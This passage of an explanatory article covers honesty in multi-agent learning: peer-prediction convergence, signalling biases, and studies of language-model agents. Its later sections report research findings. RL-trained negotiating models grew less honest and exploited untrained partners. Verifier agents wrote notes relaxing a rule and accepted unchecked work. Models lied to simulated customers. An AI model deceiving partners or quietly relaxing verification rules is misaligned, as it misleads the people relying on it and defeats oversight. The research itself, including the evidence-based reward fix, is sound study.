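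The payments prevent constant reports from building a lead. A professor who always says "strong" gains 1 whenever the other professor says "strong", then loses it in the next round, so the total stays between −1 and 1. The totals for truth and reversal always sum to zero, so when one is below zero, the other is above it.

If one professor leans towards truth and the other towards reversal, both lose on average and their preferred options' leads shrink. Eventually, a lucky run puts the same option ahead for both, and from then on each one's reports tend to reward the other for continuing with it. For the professors whose opinions match 80% of the time, once one is reliably truthful, truth earns the other 0.3 per candidate on average. Under multiplicative weights, with probabilities proportional to e raised to each option's total reward, a professor starting from equal totals would tell the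 truth about 91% of the time after ten rounds of average rewards and 99.5% after 20.

The same process can also lead professors to reverse every letter. The payments don't favour truth, so professors who start without a preference should be about as likely to settle on reversing as on reporting truthfully. Feng and colleagues count both outcomes as "truthful convergence" because a designer who knows which opinion is more common can tell them apart.

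The 2022 conference version of the proof had a gap, which a revised version closes by adding a condition. The condition requires that, as the leading option's lead grows, the chance of picking a trailing option falls fast enough for the sum of these chances to be finite. Multiplicative weights meets this condition because the chance falls exponentially. Without the condition, the probability of picking the leading option still approaches 1, but the agents might keep picking trailing options occasionally forever.

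The simulations don't test the theorem. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their program generated opinions that broke the correlation assumption, and that their measure of convergence also counted agents who settled on the same uninformative report. The theorem applies only when there are two possible reports and agents have no other reward. For example, if each recommendation also earned the professor a hire, the total reward for always saying "strong" would grow too.

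Chen and colleagues, who used peer prediction to improve language models' verdicts, also prove that their judges' final policies converge to the truth. The proof assumes that the rewards are well behaved near a truthful policy and that the judges stay close to that policy, so it shows that honest judges can remain honest. Feng and colleagues' result allows agents to start without any preference for truth.

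### Getting a channel started

Eccles and colleagues tried to prevent babbling by giving each agent a reason to use the channel before the other does. Their positive-signalling bias rewards the sender for

λH(m) − [H(m | x) − h]²

where H(m) measures how varied its messages are overall, and H(m | x) how unpredictable they are once one knows what the sender has observed. The designer chooses the weight λ and the target h, which is typically half the maximum. A sender scores well by using many messages, but different ones in different situations. The positive-listening bias rewards the receiver for the total difference between its action probabilities with the message and without it.

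In one test by Eccles and colleagues, two agents each saw a handwritten digit. The sender sent one of 20 symbols, and the receiver had to give the sum of the two digits. Both agents earned a reward of 1 if the sum was right. The best possible average reward without communication is about 0.1, and the researchers counted a run as good if it ended above 0.2.

| Bias | Good runs out of 50 | Average reward in good runs |
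|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – |
| Influence reward for the sender | 0% | – |
| Positive listening | 88% | 0.92 |
| Positive signalling | 98% | 0.99 |
| Both | 100% | 0.98 |

A bias on one agent helped the other agent first. When the receiver had to react to messages, the sender could gain by choosing them well, and once it did, the receiver gained by reading them. The influence reward that Jaques and colleagues proposed didn't help here. For a given receiver, the most influential symbol is the same whatever digit the sender sees, so the reward doesn't encourage the sender to use different symbols for different digits.

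In a harder game, one agent could see treasure in a set of tunnels and the other could reach it. The two biases together raised the share of good runs from 28% to 94%. Many pairs still learned only a limited code, such as one that reported on just one of the four tunnels.

Neither bias depends on whether messages are true. A professor who recommends the weak students and not the strong ones earns the same signalling reward as a truthful professor, and an employer earns the same listening reward for hiring candidates without a recommendation as for hiring those with one. In the digit game, the agents' shared reward makes the code useful, but a self-interested professor doesn't share the employer's reward. Eccles and colleagues warn that when agents' interests differ, both biases could make an agent easier to exploit.

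### Language models that learn from each other

Language models start with a shared language, so they skip the phase of random messages, but training can still make them less truthful. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, had a buyer and a seller exchange messages and price offers for up to six rounds, and used reinforcement learning to train an 8-billion-parameter model to increase its profit. A second model rated honesty from 0 to 4. Training only the buyer lowered its honesty by 0.35 points, and training only the seller lowered its honesty by up to 0.72.

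Training both roles together did not restore honesty. When neither side knew the other's price limit, the seller's honesty fell by 0.24 to 0.43 points, depending on the training method. The buyer became slightly more trusting, by about 0.15 points, although it should have become more sceptical in response. The pair also closed fewer deals than before training. The study covers one small model without written reasoning, so other models may learn differently.

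Accurate feedback can also teach agents to make claims they can't support. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu et al., 2026) studied pairs of language-model agents that checked each other's work over ten episodes. The rules allowed an agent to accept its partner's work only after receiving the complete work log, but the logs were too long to send, so the agents had to reject everything. After each episode, they learned whether their verdicts had matched the quality of the work. About 87% of the work was good, so an agent that followed the rules usually learned that its verdict had not matched.

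The agents wrote themselves notes relaxing the rule and began accepting work they hadn't checked. This never happened in the first episode, but over all ten, both agents accepted without the log 65% of the time. Penalising the acceptance of bad work would not reliably prevent this. If a right verdict earns 1, a wrong one loses 1 and accepting bad work loses a further λ, then accepting blindly is the better policy whenever

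λ < (4p − 2)/(1 − p)

where p is the chance that the work is good. The penalty has to be at least 11.4 when p is 0.87 and 36 when p is 0.95, so better workers make careless checking harder to deter.

Luo and colleagues instead rewarded verdicts according to the evidence behind them. A correct verdict based on the log earned 1, rejecting without the log earned 0, and accepting without it lost 1 even if the work was good. Under these rewards, agents accepted each other's work without evidence in 1% of episodes, down from 65%, and their performance on their own tasks did not detectably decline. When they received the log, the trained agents accepted work as often as before.

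### Whether honesty survives a new partner

Because separate training runs can produce different codes, agents may be truthful only to the partners they trained with. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) describes a test for this, cross-play, which pairs agents from separate runs. If half of all professor–employer pairs learn that 1 means "strong" and half learn that 0 does, every pair communicates perfectly and its employer averages 1/3. Shuffling the partners then makes half of the employers hire the weak two-thirds of candidates instead of the strong third, and the overall average falls to −1/6.

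*Drawing with Strangers* (2026), which studies agents that communicate by sketching, found that agents from larger training populations were easier for independently trained groups to understand. Garrido-Merchán describes other-play, which randomly relabels the partner's policy during training so that agents can't rely on arbitrary labels. In the letter game, this would leave the professor with no usable code, since the two letters differ only in their labels. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) avoids the problem by testing agents that use ordinary language.

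Even when agents share a language and agree on what its labels mean, an honest agent might not stay honest. Luo and colleagues paired a trained agent with an untrained copy of the same model, which accepted work without evidence. The trained agent kept withholding its own acceptance, and its partner's behaviour did not change. The trained behaviour also persisted when the researchers reworded the rule or halved or doubled the message limit. These results are encouraging, but both agents were built on the same model, and the task had an explicit rule that a program could check.

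*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) found that in simulated customer conversations, the customer's initial trust hardly affected how often models lied, but strongly affected whether the lies worked. Fine-tuning a few open models on their more honest replies reduced the lying.

Habits learned in self-play also carry over when they harm the partner. Miceli-Barone and colleagues paired their jointly trained model with an untrained one, and the trained model moved prices in its own favour both as buyer and as seller. The effect was two to three times larger when it was the seller.
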